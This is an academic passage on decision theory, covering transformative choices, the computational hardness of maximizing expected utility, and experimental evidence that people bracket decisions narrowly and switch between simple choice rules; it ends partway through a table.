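Paul's main objection is that this requires her to base an intimate decision on other people's experience instead of her own sense of what her life would be like. That may be alienating, but people often rely on others' testimony without being irrational. A more practical difficulty is deciding who counts as similar to her. If parents close to her age are mostly happy and those with a similar temperament are not, the answer could depend on which group she uses.

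Pettigrew's first reply also does not settle whose preferences count. Suppose the woman now assigns a utility of 40 to parenthood and 60 to a childless life, but knows that if she had a child, she would assign 90 to parenthood. If she remained childless, her preferences would stay the same. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the utilities that a person's past, present and future selves would assign. If her future self gets weight w and her present self gets the rest, having a child scores 40 + 50w and remaining childless scores 60, so she should have a child if w is above 0.4.

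The calculation is easy once she has the weight, but the axioms do not determine that weight. They also do not determine a common scale for her two selves, since the zero and unit of each utility function are arbitrary. If her future self's utility for parenthood were 65 instead of 90 on the shared scale, w would have to be above 0.8.

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative Experience, Awareness Growth, and the Limits of Rational Planning*, instead attribute the difficulty to the person's expectation that her awareness will grow. On their view, a person facing such a choice knows neither which outcome will occur nor what all the possible outcomes are. A future parent, for instance, may be unable to describe some of the joys and fears she will have.

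They argue that Paul is wrong to think the principles of rational choice give no guidance in such cases, because the principles can be extended to cover them. The woman could, for example, include a catch-all outcome for aspects of parenthood that she cannot yet imagine. This seems to describe her position better than a complete list of possible utilities would. But Awareness Reflection does not cover a parent who comes to value independence less, because that change is more than the discovery of a possibility she had overlooked. The woman still needs some way to weigh what she wants now against what she will want as a parent.

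## Whether maximizing expected utility can be computed

An agent who has a list of options, a complete and stable ranking of outcomes, and a probability for every state still has to find the option with the highest expected utility. When the conservationist had two or three options, this took a few multiplications. But if each option is a combination of many smaller choices, there can be too many options for any person or computer to evaluate.

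### The knapsack problem

Suppose the conservationist has a fixed budget and a list of projects, each with a cost and a utility. She wants the affordable set of projects with the highest total utility. Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem, after a hiker choosing what to pack under a weight limit. It involves no uncertainty and the utilities add up, so it is an unusually simple case of maximizing expected utility.

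Ten projects can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets, and each extra project doubles the number. Thirty projects can form about 1.07 billion sets. A computer that checks a billion sets per second would need about one second for 30 projects but more than 36 years for 60.

An obvious shortcut is the greedy method, which takes projects in order of utility per dollar until no more fit. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) gives an example with ten items, which we can treat as projects to choose from with a budget of $265,000. The projects are already in order of utility per dollar.

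| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
| Cost ($ thousand) | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

The greedy method selects projects A to E, which cost $223,000 and have a total utility of 322. It leaves $42,000 unspent because the cheapest remaining project costs $43,000. The best set is B, E and H, which uses the whole budget and has a utility of 375. This set excludes A, the project with the most utility per dollar.

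### Polynomial time and NP-hardness

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how quickly the time needed to solve it grows with the length of its description. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it never takes more than k·nᶜ steps, where n is the length of the description and k and c are fixed numbers. Doubling n from 30 to 60 multiplies n² by four but 2ⁿ by about a billion. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, and P is the class of tractable yes-or-no problems.

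The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One example is whether the conservationist can afford a set of projects worth at least 370. If someone suggests B, E and H, she can check by adding up three costs and three utilities. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for all of them. Finding the best knapsack is NP-hard. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe the conjecture that there are none, which is written P ≠ NP.

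These definitions concern the worst case, because an algorithm must meet the time limit on every instance of the problem. An NP-hard problem can still have many easy instances. For example, if the conservationist can afford every project, she doesn't have to choose among them.

### The cost of updating probabilities

An agent with only two options may still find it hard to choose, because she first has to work out her probabilities. Liu (2026) isolates this problem in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* by keeping the options, states and utilities fixed.

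Suppose the conservationist commissions a trial of the moth that will produce either a favourable or an unfavourable report. She knows exactly how the trial works, including every random step, but nobody has told her how likely a favourable report is in each state. She needs these probabilities to update her beliefs. If the trial has 100 random steps with two possible results each, it can unfold in 2¹⁰⁰ ways.

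Liu proves that a polynomial-time method can pick the best option after every report from every such trial only if one option is best in all states. The conservationist has no such option, since she should release the moth if it would eat the cactus and not otherwise. The proof assumes that P ≠ PP, where PP is a class that includes the problem of deciding whether more than half of all possible inputs make a logical formula true. Choosing is hard because her updated probability may be extremely close to 0.2, the point at which she should switch, so a tiny difference in likelihoods determines the right choice.

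Accepting an approximately optimal choice does not help if she wants a guarantee that holds for every report. Liu's model requires positive utilities, so suppose that the wasteful failure is worth 1 to her instead of 0. She can then secure at least 20% of the best available expected utility without reading the report, by always keeping the status quo. If P ≠ NP, no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee her even 21%.

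The 20% figure depends on the arbitrary zero of her utility scale. If she added 100 to every utility, she could secure 84% by always releasing the moth. On either scale, though, she can't guarantee doing better than she would by ignoring the report.

The problem is much easier if she only needs to do well on average. For each state, she can simulate the trial many times on a computer and count how often it produces the report she received. Liu shows that if there are not too many possible reports, such sampling can come as close to the optimum as she likes, short of reaching it, with any fixed level of confidence below certainty. If the number of possible reports can grow exponentially, even this weaker guarantee is intractable, assuming a further conjecture.

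### Many decisions at once

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, returns to the cost of finding the best option and asks which expected utility maximizers could make all their choices in polynomial time. The model has the following parts:

- An outcome is a vector (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), such as an investor's income from each of n assets.
- For each asset, the agent picks one lottery from a short menu. She can combine these picks freely. With two lotteries per asset, 30 assets give over a billion combinations, although a description of the problem lists only 60 lotteries.
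- A Turing machine, which is an abstract computer that can run any algorithm, reads the description and makes the choice. The time it takes may grow at most polynomially with the length of the description.
- The agent counts as rational if her choices from every menu maximize the expected value of the same continuous utility function.

Camara's first theorem also assumes symmetry, which means that the agent doesn't care which asset produces which income. If P ≠ NP, a rational agent with symmetric preferences can choose in polynomial time only if her utility function is additively separable, so that

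u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)

Maximizing expected utility is NP-hard for every symmetric utility function that is not separable. An agent with a separable function can consider each asset on its own, so with 30 assets she has to evaluate only 60 lotteries. Her choices are indistinguishable from narrow choice bracketing, in which a person makes each decision as if the others did not exist.

This is a strong restriction on investors, who presumably care about total income. A function of the total is additively separable only if it is linear. The square root, for example, is not additively separable, since √(9 + 16) = 5 but √9 + √16 = 7. An investor with a linear utility function is risk neutral. So an investor who cares only about total income and dislikes risk cannot maximize expected utility on every menu in polynomial time.

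Camara illustrates the difficulty with a person who can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. For each of two fruits, she chooses whether to receive it if a coin lands heads or if it lands tails. She should choose heads for one and tails for the other, which guarantees her a piece of fruit. Someone who considers each fruit separately is indifferent between heads and tails, so she may choose the same side for both and get nothing half the time. The proof uses many decisions and many equally likely states, with each lottery paying out in only some of them. Maximizing the number of states in which at least one lottery pays out is then equivalent to a known NP-hard problem, that of making as many "this or that" statements true as possible.

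This result depends largely on correlated payoffs. If the lotteries are independent and the investor's aversion to risk doesn't depend on her wealth, her utility has the form −e^(−a × total), and its expected value is a product of separate factors, one for each asset. She can therefore choose each lottery separately even though she dislikes risk. The theorem still rules her out because it requires her to handle correlated lotteries too. That requirement is reasonable, since the prices of many real assets rise and fall together.

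Additive utility doesn't make every problem easy to compute either. Camara's theorem requires the agent to handle menus on which one choice doesn't restrict the others. If she also has a budget, she may face a knapsack problem, which can be hard to solve.

### Decisions that depend on each other

Symmetry is less plausible for consumers, because a winter coat and sunscreen are not interchangeable. Camara therefore proves a more general theorem that allows some decisions to affect others.

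Suppose a woman is choosing one of ten cities and one of two versions of each of 30 products. How much she values each product depends on the city but not on the other products. There are more than ten billion combinations, but she can first find the best version of every product for each city, which takes 10 × 30 × 2 = 600 evaluations, and then compare the ten cities. Camara calls such methods dynamic choice bracketing.

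They work only if few decisions are entangled. We can draw a dot for each decision and a line between any two that the agent can't evaluate separately. In the example, the city has a line to every product, but no two products have a line between them. We can then simplify the drawing by deleting dots or merging two connected dots into one. Camara proves that the agent can maximize expected utility in polynomial time only if the largest fully connected group we can produce this way grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. This condition, which Camara calls Hadwiger separability, is also sufficient for menus on which the agent can combine her picks freely, if she can compute her utility function efficiently and prepare for menus of a given size in advance. With symmetric preferences, either no two decisions are connected or all of them are, which leads back to the first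 theorem.

### The trilemma

An agent whose utility function is not separable could keep to the axioms by maximizing the expected value of a different function that is. Camara shows how badly this can work out. Suppose an investor wants to maximize the expected square root of her total income from 98 assets, and there are 100 equally likely states. For each asset, she chooses between two lotteries:

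- Shared: pays 1 in states 99 and 100, the same two states for every asset
- Separate: pays 1 in a single state, which is different for each asset

If she maximizes a separable function that increases with income, she picks the shared lottery every time, because it pays twice as often as a separate one. She then receives 98 in two states and nothing in the others, so her expected square root is 0.02 × √98, or about 0.198. The best plan is to pick one shared lottery and 97 separate ones, which pays 1 in 99 of the 100 states and gives an expected square root of 0.99. Her choice achieves about 20% of that. With 9,998 assets and 10,000 states, it would achieve about 2% of the best value.

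A greedy method does much better. It chooses for one asset at a time, taking earlier picks into account and counting later ones as paying nothing. It picks the shared lottery for the first asset, which scores 0.02. For the second asset, another shared lottery would raise the score to 0.028 and a separate one to 0.03, so it picks the separate one. Continuing in this way, it reaches the best plan.

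The greedy method won't always find the best plan, but it guarantees at least half of the best possible value for any objective that never falls when income rises and has diminishing returns. It also violates the continuity axiom, because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones. Camara proves that for many objectives, including the expected square root of total income, no polynomial-time method that obeys the expected utility axioms can guarantee any fixed share of the best value. The trilemma is that choices for these objectives can have any two of three properties (tractability, near-optimality and consistency with the axioms) but not all three.

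An agent can run both methods on each menu and take whichever plan is better by her own objective. She will then never do worse than if she had obeyed the axioms, and will sometimes do much better. This is a good argument against requiring her choices to fit a utility function. But it relies on comparing the methods by the expected value of what she wants, so it keeps expected utility as a standard.

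### The conjectures behind the theorems

All these results depend on unproved conjectures about computation.

| Result | Conjecture |
|---|---|
| Camara: symmetric preferences | P ≠ NP |
| Camara: the trilemma | NP ⊄ P/poly |
| Camara: preferences of any kind | Non-uniform exponential time hypothesis |
| Liu: exact choice after every report | P ≠ PP |
| Liu: approximate choice after every report | P ≠ NP |
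| Liu: approximate choice on average | BPP ≠ SZK |

NP ⊄ P/poly means that some problems in NP remain intractable even with a hint of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the problem's description. Under the stronger non-uniform exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, in less than exponential time, even with such hints. BPP contains the problems that algorithms can solve quickly by making random choices, and SZK includes the problem of telling whether two random processes produce similar results.

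In a 2018 poll that Camara cites, 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed that P ≠ NP. *Computational foundations of the human world* (May 2026) still describes it as a conjecture, and Liu (31 August 2026) assumes it along with P ≠ PP and BPP ≠ SZK. Each of Camara's two stronger conjectures implies P ≠ NP, but either could be false even if P ≠ NP is true, so the trilemma and the general theorem are less secure than the theorem about symmetric preferences.

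### Whether people bracket narrowly

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave a well-known example of narrow bracketing in 1981. They asked people to make two decisions together:

- $240 for certain, or a 25% chance of $1,000
- a loss of $750 for certain, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whether they win or lose.

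*Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2020) presents a way to test whether each individual brackets narrowly or broadly. Participants made five decisions, each with one or two parts. In every part they divided a budget between two goods, and their payoff depended only on the total across the parts. The goods were risky assets in one experiment, payments to two anonymous people in another, and items with known values in a shopping task.

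Across the three experiments, narrow bracketing best described 68–78% of participants and broad bracketing 6–13%. In one part of a decision about payments to two other people, narrow bracketers gave the recipients $7.75 and $8.25 on average. Broad bracketers gave them $14 and $2 in that part and $0 and $12 in the other, so that each received $14 in total. In the shopping task, narrow bracketers earned an average of $1.34 less than broad bracketers from the two-part decisions.

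Camara's theorems predict behaviour like this, but they don't explain it here, because the decisions were not computationally hard. Combining two parts required only addition. People also handled the individual budgets well. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* reports that 91% of allocations in the one-part shopping decisions earned the highest possible payoff. When Ellis and Freeman encouraged people to look at both parts in a follow-up, more of them did, but this had little effect on how many bracketed broadly. People might be applying a habit that works well when they face hundreds of decisions, but these experiments can't show where the habit comes from.

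### How people solve knapsack problems

Carsten Murawski and Peter Bossaerts (*How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, 2016) tested 20 people on the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard in general. Each person attempted eight instances twice, clicking on items to add or remove them while the computer displayed the total value and weight. Participants had four minutes per attempt and earned up to $4 for it, depending on how close their total value was to the best possible.

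Participants found the best set in 37.4% of attempts. The success rate ranged from about 3% on the hardest problem to 74% on the easiest. Many didn't realize they had succeeded, since 31% of those who found the best set on their first attempt failed to find it on their second.

Murawski and Bossaerts measured each problem's difficulty with an algorithm designed by Sartaj Sahni. It tries every possible starting set of k items and fills the remaining space by the greedy method. The harder the problem, the larger k must be to find the best set. In the conservationist's example, k is 3. If she starts with only one or two of B, E and H, the greedy method adds A, which is not in the best set. Bossaerts and colleagues report that about 77% of participants in the experiment solved the problems with a k of 0, but only 7% solved those with a k of 4.

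People seemed to work similarly to the algorithm. They tended to start with the items that had the most value per unit of weight, then looked for improvements. But they rarely removed an incorrect item they had added early.

Later research supports the link between computational difficulty and human performance. *Computational cognitive requirements of random decision problems* reports that people did worse on computationally harder instances of the knapsack problem, the travelling salesperson problem and a logic problem. Bossaerts (2026), in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, reviews two decades of such studies and concludes that complexity theory can predict how much effort people make and how well they do. People don't seem to decide in advance how much effort a hard problem deserves. They also neither handle the uncertainty caused by complexity as rational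 decision theory prescribes nor simply avoid it.

### Acting as if one had done the calculation

Savage's defenders can reply that an agent need not calculate, as long as she chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility. Bossaerts and colleagues call this a false defence, because if her choices match the answers to an intractable problem, she must have solved it somehow, and then it was not intractable. Camara's *Tractable Choice* gives a similar reply to the objection that people are not Turing machines. If a person could reliably make intractable choices by any means, computer scientists could use her choices to solve problems they have failed to solve for decades.

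This argument refutes the claim that people choose as if they maximized expected utility in every possible decision. It does not affect the purely representational reading of the theory, on which a utility function only summarizes choices someone has already made.

Bossaerts and colleagues also object to completeness. Ten goods form 1,024 possible baskets, and they estimate that ranking them could take more than 100 million comparisons. That figure is too high, because it is the number of ways to rank ten items when ties are possible. The baskets form only 523,776 pairs, and a good sorting method needs fewer than 10,000 comparisons to rank them. But the objection holds for larger sets of goods, and a typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 different items.

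Murawski and Bossaerts conclude that if an optimization problem is intractable, the agent's preferences are effectively incomplete. But on Gustafsson's account of preferences as dispositions, the conservationist's preferences can still be complete, because she can easily compare any two sets of projects. She lacks a quick way to find the set she ranks highest, which is a problem for the decision rule rather than for completeness.

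Bossaerts and colleagues also raise an objection about learning. Suppose an investor can buy securities that each pay $1 or nothing with equal probability, and she receives 30 signals about each one that are right 70% of the time. If she follows the majority of the signals, she will be right about 99% of the time. Now suppose there is one security for each of the conservationist's ten projects, and it pays $1 if that project belongs to the best set. The investor already has all the information she needs, but she doesn't know what follows from it. She could sample random sets of projects and update her probabilities after each one. This would keep her beliefs consistent, as Savage's axioms require, but a well-designed algorithm would often find the answer faster, and the axioms don't require her to learn efficiently.

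### Whether hard cases are common

An NP-hard problem might rarely be hard in practice. In the conservationist's knapsack problem, whether she can reach a certain total utility within her budget is usually obvious when the target is very low or very high. The University of Melbourne's *Phase transitions in the knapsack problem* reports that computing time and human effort both peak near the threshold between achievable and unachievable targets. Bossaerts and colleagues write that little is known about where everyday decisions fall, but that many of the real-world instances researchers have studied have turned out to be highly complex.

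Camara answers differently, using the example of an algorithm that takes one minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest. A sensible person would run it for a minute and, if it hadn't finished, pick a reasonable option. This method is tractable, but it is not rational by the standard definition, which requires choosing optimally every time. Camara concludes that anyone who dislikes worst-case analysis should change the definition of rationality, not that of tractability.

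That is correct as a point about definitions, but it leaves defenders of expected utility theory a strong reply, since an economist who predicted that this person would maximize expected utility would be right 99% of the time. Camara's theorems therefore don't show that people will bracket narrowly in the decisions they usually face.

The theorems also don't imply that any particular decision is too hard. They concern how computing time grows over an unlimited range of menus, and an algorithm can memorize the best choice for any finite number of them. Most participants in the knapsack experiments failed on problems with only 10 to 12 items, which a computer can solve almost instantly by checking every set. Limits on memory and arithmetic affect people on problems much smaller than those that NP-hardness would make impractical for a computer.

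### Whether approximation is enough

The participants in the knapsack experiment usually missed the best set but lost little value as a result, achieving 97.4% of the maximum on average. Filling the knapsack at random would have achieved 85.3%, so they closed about four fifths of the gap between random filling and the maximum. They even came closer to the maximum on the problems that fewer people solved.

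It matters more to an economist who wants to predict choices. In the conservationist's example, projects A, B, C, D and G cost $257,000 and have a total utility of 367, which is 98% of the maximum. But only B is also in the best set, which consists of B, E and H. If she funded the first set, an economist who predicted the best set would be nearly right about her total utility but would miss four of the five projects she funded.

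A good approximation is also not always available. For the knapsack problem, Sahni's algorithm tries every starting set of k projects and guarantees at least k/(k + 1) of the best value, so sets of nine guarantee 90% in polynomial time. But Liu shows that no efficient method for updating after every possible report can guarantee any improvement on ignoring the report. The greedy method in Camara's trilemma guarantees half of the best value, but only by violating the axioms.

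### What a finite set of choices can reveal

A 2011 result by Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman seems to conflict with Camara's. They studied consumers who choose bundles of goods within a budget, and proved that if some utility function fits a finite set of observed choices, then so does one that the consumer could maximize in polynomial time. So an economist can never conclude from a consumer's purchases that the consumer must be solving an intractable problem.

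The results are compatible. As Camara explains, Echenique and his colleagues start with a finite record of riskless choices, while Camara considers what an agent would choose from every possible menu of lotteries. A finite record leaves most of the agent's choices unspecified, so a tractable utility function can still fit it.

This is a good defence of using expected utility theory to summarize data, but a weaker defence of using it to learn what the consumer values. The tractable function may fit every recorded purchase and still misrepresent what she is trying to achieve. An investor who always picks the shared lottery looks like someone who cares about each asset separately, although she may want a reliable total income.

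## Evidence that people change their decision rules

People who cannot work out which option has the highest expected utility can still choose by a simpler rule. They might use the same rule for every task or change rules between tasks. Expected utility theory assumes a fixed rule for combining probabilities and values, so neither a deadline nor the other available options should change how someone values an option.

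### Five rules and four gambles

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, gave students sets of gambles like this one:

| | State 1 (0.02) | State 2 (0.56) | State 3 (0.01) | State 4 (0.41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.89 | $6.77 | $2.92 | $5.62 |
| B | $4.31 | $2.77 | $7.13 | $2.46 |
| C | $3.24 | $8.10 | $4.94 | $1.83 |
| D | $9.07 | $7.00 | $1.00 | $4.21 |

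The columns could also be attributes of a product, with the numbers in brackets showing how much each attribute matters. Five well-known rules lead to three different choices:

- Weighted adding: multiply each payoff by its probability, add up the results and choose the highest total. If utility equals dollars, this is expected utility maximization. A wins with $6.16, ahead of D with $5.84.
- Equal weights: add up the payoffs and ignore the probabilities. D wins with $21.28, ahead of C with $18.11.
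- Lexicographic choice: look only at the most important column and choose the best option there, using the next column only to break a tie. C wins because it pays the most in state 2.
- Elimination by aspects: set a minimum, drop every option that falls below it in the most important column, then do the same in the next most important, until one option is left. With a minimum of $5, B drops out in state 2 and C and D drop out in state 4, so A wins. With a minimum of $4, D wins.
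- Take-the-best: to judge which of two things scores higher on something, go through the clues from most to least reliable and decide by the first one that distinguishes them. This is lexicographic choice applied to a question of fact. If we treat the states as clues, in order of probability, C beats each of the others.

Satisficing is another such rule. So is comparing two options at a time and keeping the one that is better in more columns.

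A single choice doesn't reveal which rule someone used. A person who picks D may have ignored the probabilities, or she may have maximized expected utility while caring only about winning at least $7. D gives her a 58% chance of that, and C gives her 56%. Researchers therefore also study how people look for information.

### Accuracy and effort

Payne and his colleagues broke each rule down into elementary operations, such as reading a payoff, comparing two payoffs, adding, multiplying and eliminating an option. The number of operations measures the effort a rule takes. They measured its accuracy as

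(expected value of the rule's choice − expected value of a random choice) / (highest expected value − expected value of a random choice)

In the table above, a random choice is worth $5.03 on average, so lexicographic choice has an accuracy of (5.40 − 5.03) / (6.16 − 5.03), or about 0.33. Equal weights has an accuracy of 0.71.

They then ran ten rules on computer-generated problems with two, five or eight options and as many attributes, 200 problems for each of 288 combinations of conditions. Some of the results were:

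| | Operations | Accuracy, similar probabilities | Accuracy, unequal probabilities | Accuracy, unequal probabilities, limit of 50 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | 160 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Equal weights | 85 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Lexicographic choice | 60 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Elimination by aspects | 88 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Lexicographic choice achieved 90% of the possible improvement over chance with less than half the effort of weighted adding, but only when some states were much more likely than others. Under a tight time limit, weighted adding did worst of the four rules. It examined each option thoroughly, and time often ran out before it had covered them all, so rules that looked briefly at every option did better.

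### Watching people choose

If people adapt by using the rules that worked best in these simulations, they should evaluate whole gambles when the probabilities are similar, and compare the gambles' payoffs in the most likely states when the probabilities are unequal or time is short. Payne and colleagues tested this with 16 students, who each saw 20 sets of four gambles, once with no time limit and once with a 15-second limit. At the end, each student played one of the gambles they had chosen and could win up to $9.99.

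A program called Mouselab hid each number in a box that opened only while the cursor was on it, and recorded every move. The researchers scored each search on a scale from −1 to +1. A search scored +1 if the student moved only between boxes for the same gamble, and −1 if the student moved only between gambles within the same state.

The average score was −0.12 when the probabilities were similar and −0.37 when they were unequal. The time limit lowered the score much less, from −0.22 to −0.28, and this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students with a time limit opened about 17 boxes instead of 35 and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67.

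In a further experiment, ten students had 25 seconds to choose. They worked faster than they did without a limit, but their pattern of search didn't change. Payne and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure first speed up, then concentrate on the most important information, and change rules only if this is not enough. That order is plausible, but the evidence for it is a comparison between two small groups. Payne and colleagues also cite a 1976 finding by Payne that people use simplifying rules more often when there are more options.

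The effect of unequal probabilities on how people search is the best evidence here that they care about accuracy as well as effort. In the simulations, the spread of the probabilities barely changed how much work each rule took, but it changed which simple rule found the better gambles. However, searching differently does not prove that someone has switched rules. In one problem, a single state had a probability of 0.86, so a person calculating expected values could sensibly look at that state first and skip payoffs too unlikely to affect the answer.

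### Learning which rule works

The students with a 15-second limit had an average accuracy of 0.33 in the first half of the experiment and 0.63 in the second, about the same as without a limit. This suggests that people need experience to find a suitable rule.

Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed a theory of how this happens, called strategy selection learning. A person has a score q for each rule she knows, which represents how well she expects it to do. She uses rule i with probability

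q(i) / (sum of the scores of all her rules)

and then adds whatever she earns to the score of the rule she used. In their experiments, people chose repeatedly between investments. Lieder and Griffiths, in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, report that when a single attribute determined the better investment, people learned within minutes to ignore the others. When it did not, they learned to combine attributes.

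In *The importance of learning when making inferences*, Rieskamp (2008) applied the theory to an experiment by Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks. Their 24 participants judged 180 times which of two company shares would do better. They earned 7 pence for each correct answer and could buy up to six clues at 1 penny each. Guessing without clues earned 3.5 pence on average, while buying all six left a profit of at most 1 penny. Anyone who compared costs and benefits at the start should therefore have chosen a rule that used few clues.

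Rieskamp estimated that participants' average initial probability of using weighted adding was 0.59, against 0.41 for take-the-best, and that 14 of the 24 leaned towards weighted adding. These estimates imply starting scores of about 74 for weighted adding and 52 for take-the-best. If a participant then earned 7 pence ten times using take-the-best and nothing using weighted adding, the score for take-the-best would rise to 122 and its probability to 0.62. By the end of the experiment, 11 participants appeared to be using take-the-best and nine appeared to be using a rule that weighed up several clues.

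Later work also suggests that people start by combining information. In *The environment matters*, 240 people worked alone or in pairs on tasks that favoured either weighted adding or take-the-best. They did better from the start when the task favoured weighted adding. When it favoured take-the-best, they had to learn to switch to it, and pairs learned faster than individuals.

Rieskamp acknowledges that nobody can observe a rule directly and that a model without separate rules might explain the same behaviour. Lieder and Griffiths object that the theory covers only which rule works best on average in an environment and ignores the features of each problem. The Mouselab students saw their problems in random order and still searched differently depending on the probabilities, which a single average score for each rule cannot explain.

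### Predicting thousands of choices

Psychologists and economists have proposed many alternatives to expected utility theory for risky choice, and *To each their own theory* puts the number of competing theories at 65 or more. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) compared whole classes of theory using 9,831 choices between two gambles, far more than any earlier study. They trained neural networks to predict how many people would choose each gamble, and restricted what each network could take into account. For expected utility theory, for example, the network could learn any utility function but had to weight each outcome's utility by its stated probability and add the results.

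| | How the model values a gamble | Majority choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | One utility function, stated probabilities | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | One utility function, one function for weighting probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two functions of each kind, blended according to both gambles | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted network | No separate values: it can use anything about both gambles | 84.81% |

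The mixture has two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses more weight. It also has two weighting functions, one that leaves probabilities roughly as they are and one that exaggerates small ones. The highest and lowest payoffs, and how much the payoffs vary, best predict which utility function the model uses. If one gamble is better than the other in every outcome, the model predicts, without doing this calculation, that a fixed share of people will choose the worse one.

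This is good evidence against the requirement that a gamble's value not depend on the alternative. But the improvement over expected utility theory is less than 3.5 percentage points, so a fixed rule with a flexible utility function still predicts most majority choices. The main data are also averages across people, who could each be following a different fixed rule. Peterson and colleagues partly address this by adjusting the mixture to individuals. The adjusted mixture had an average squared error of 0.058, compared with 0.063 for a standard version of prospect theory.

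Some of the apparent complexity may come from careless answers. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) found that networks trained on these online choices predicted laboratory choices poorly, and vice versa. Online participants split more evenly between the gambles, even when one was clearly better, which suggests that some were guessing. Adding guessing and other noise to a network trained on laboratory data reduced its mean squared error (times 100) on the online test problems from 2.77 to 1.53. Noise accounted for more than half of the discrepancy between the two datasets. The fixed share of people who choose a clearly worse gamble may therefore reflect inattention rather than a special rule for such problems.

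Zhu, Peterson and colleagues extended the method to two-player games in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025). They used more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 games to train a network that predicted choices better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour. However, better prediction does not show that people switch rules, because one complicated rule could produce the same choices.

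### When simple rules predict better

So far, simple rules have been a way to save effort at some cost in accuracy. But Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein, who proposed take-the-best in 1996, showed in computer simulations that it could match and sometimes beat more complex rules at judging facts. Ignoring information can help when a person has to learn from a small sample how much each clue matters. Her average error then has three parts:

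expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far her predictions would be off on average, over many possible samples. Variance is how much they would change from one sample to another. Noise is whatever nobody could predict.

Suppose the moth clears 2 hectares more cactus at wet sites than at dry ones. A conservationist who ignores rainfall is always wrong about this difference by 2 hectares, a squared error of 4. A colleague estimates the difference from earlier pairs of wet and dry sites. The estimate is unbiased, but if the difference between paired sites has a variance of 36, the average of n pairs has a variance of 36/n. The colleague's average squared error is therefore 7.2 with five pairs, which is worse than ignoring rainfall, and 1.8 with 20 pairs, which is better.

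A simple rule may also have no extra bias. Suppose the correct weights for four yes-or-no clues are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each clue is worth more than all the later ones combined, so take-the-best always gives the same answer as weighted adding, and a person needs to know only the order of the clues. If the weights are 4, 3, 3 and 2, the last three clues together outweigh the first by 8 to 4, and take-the-best can give the wrong answer. Gigerenzer and his colleagues call a rule ecologically rational when it suits the structure of the environment.

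Critics reply that the result depends on which environments researchers choose. In 1980, Warren Thorngate concluded from simulations that people might lose little by ignoring probabilities, but his method of generating gambles kept the probabilities similar. Payne and colleagues found that equal weights did much worse when the probabilities varied more. Equal weights also did worse when they removed every option that was no better than some other option on any attribute. With similar probabilities, this reduced accuracy from 0.89 to 0.41 for equal weights and from 0.62 to 0.07 for the rule that counts wins, but hardly changed it for lexicographic choice. Lieder and Griffiths observe that people who consider simple rules irrational emphasize cases where the rules fail, while defenders emphasize cases where they work.

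The comparison also depends on which complex rule is used. The colleague could halve the estimate from five pairs of sites to allow for the small sample. The bias would then be 1 and the variance 7.2/4 = 1.8, for a total of 2.8, which is lower than the total from either ignoring rainfall or trusting the estimate fully. Bayesian statisticians routinely make such adjustments. The case for simple rules is strongest when people don't know how far to adjust or can't spare the effort.

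### What someone like me does

All these rules compare options by what they offer. March's textbook describes another way to decide, which he calls the logic of appropriateness. A person using it asks what kind of situation she is in, what kind of person she is, and what someone like her does in that situation.

Suppose professional conservationists never release a foreign insect without a quarantine trial. The conservationist recognizes that this rule applies to her case and orders the trial, without comparing the expected utilities of release and the status quo. She might choose a holiday by price, and a school by what she thinks a good parent would do. Her roles can also conflict. As a professional she would wait for the trial, but as a good neighbour she might want to release the insect now to help a farmer whose land is being overrun by cactus.

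Expected utility theory can account for her choice by including guilt and damage to her reputation in her utilities. If these would lower the expected utility of immediate release from 50 to 15, she should prefer the status quo at 20. But this explains her behaviour only if we can measure the guilt without inferring it from the fact that she kept the rule. One test would be to raise the benefits of release. If she is weighing consequences, she should eventually choose release. Another would be to keep every payoff the same and remind her of a different role. If her choice changes but what she would feel guilty about doesn't, she is probably following the rule for that role.

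### One rule that counts effort

Economists can reply similarly to all the evidence in this section. A person who switches from weighted adding to lexicographic choice may be following one fixed rule, which is to use whichever method gives the best result after allowing for the effort it takes. Payne and colleagues accept that counting the effort of deciding would preserve the idea of calculated rationality.

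Their simulations show how this could work. Suppose each operation costs 0.002 units of accuracy:

| | Similar probabilities | Unequal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
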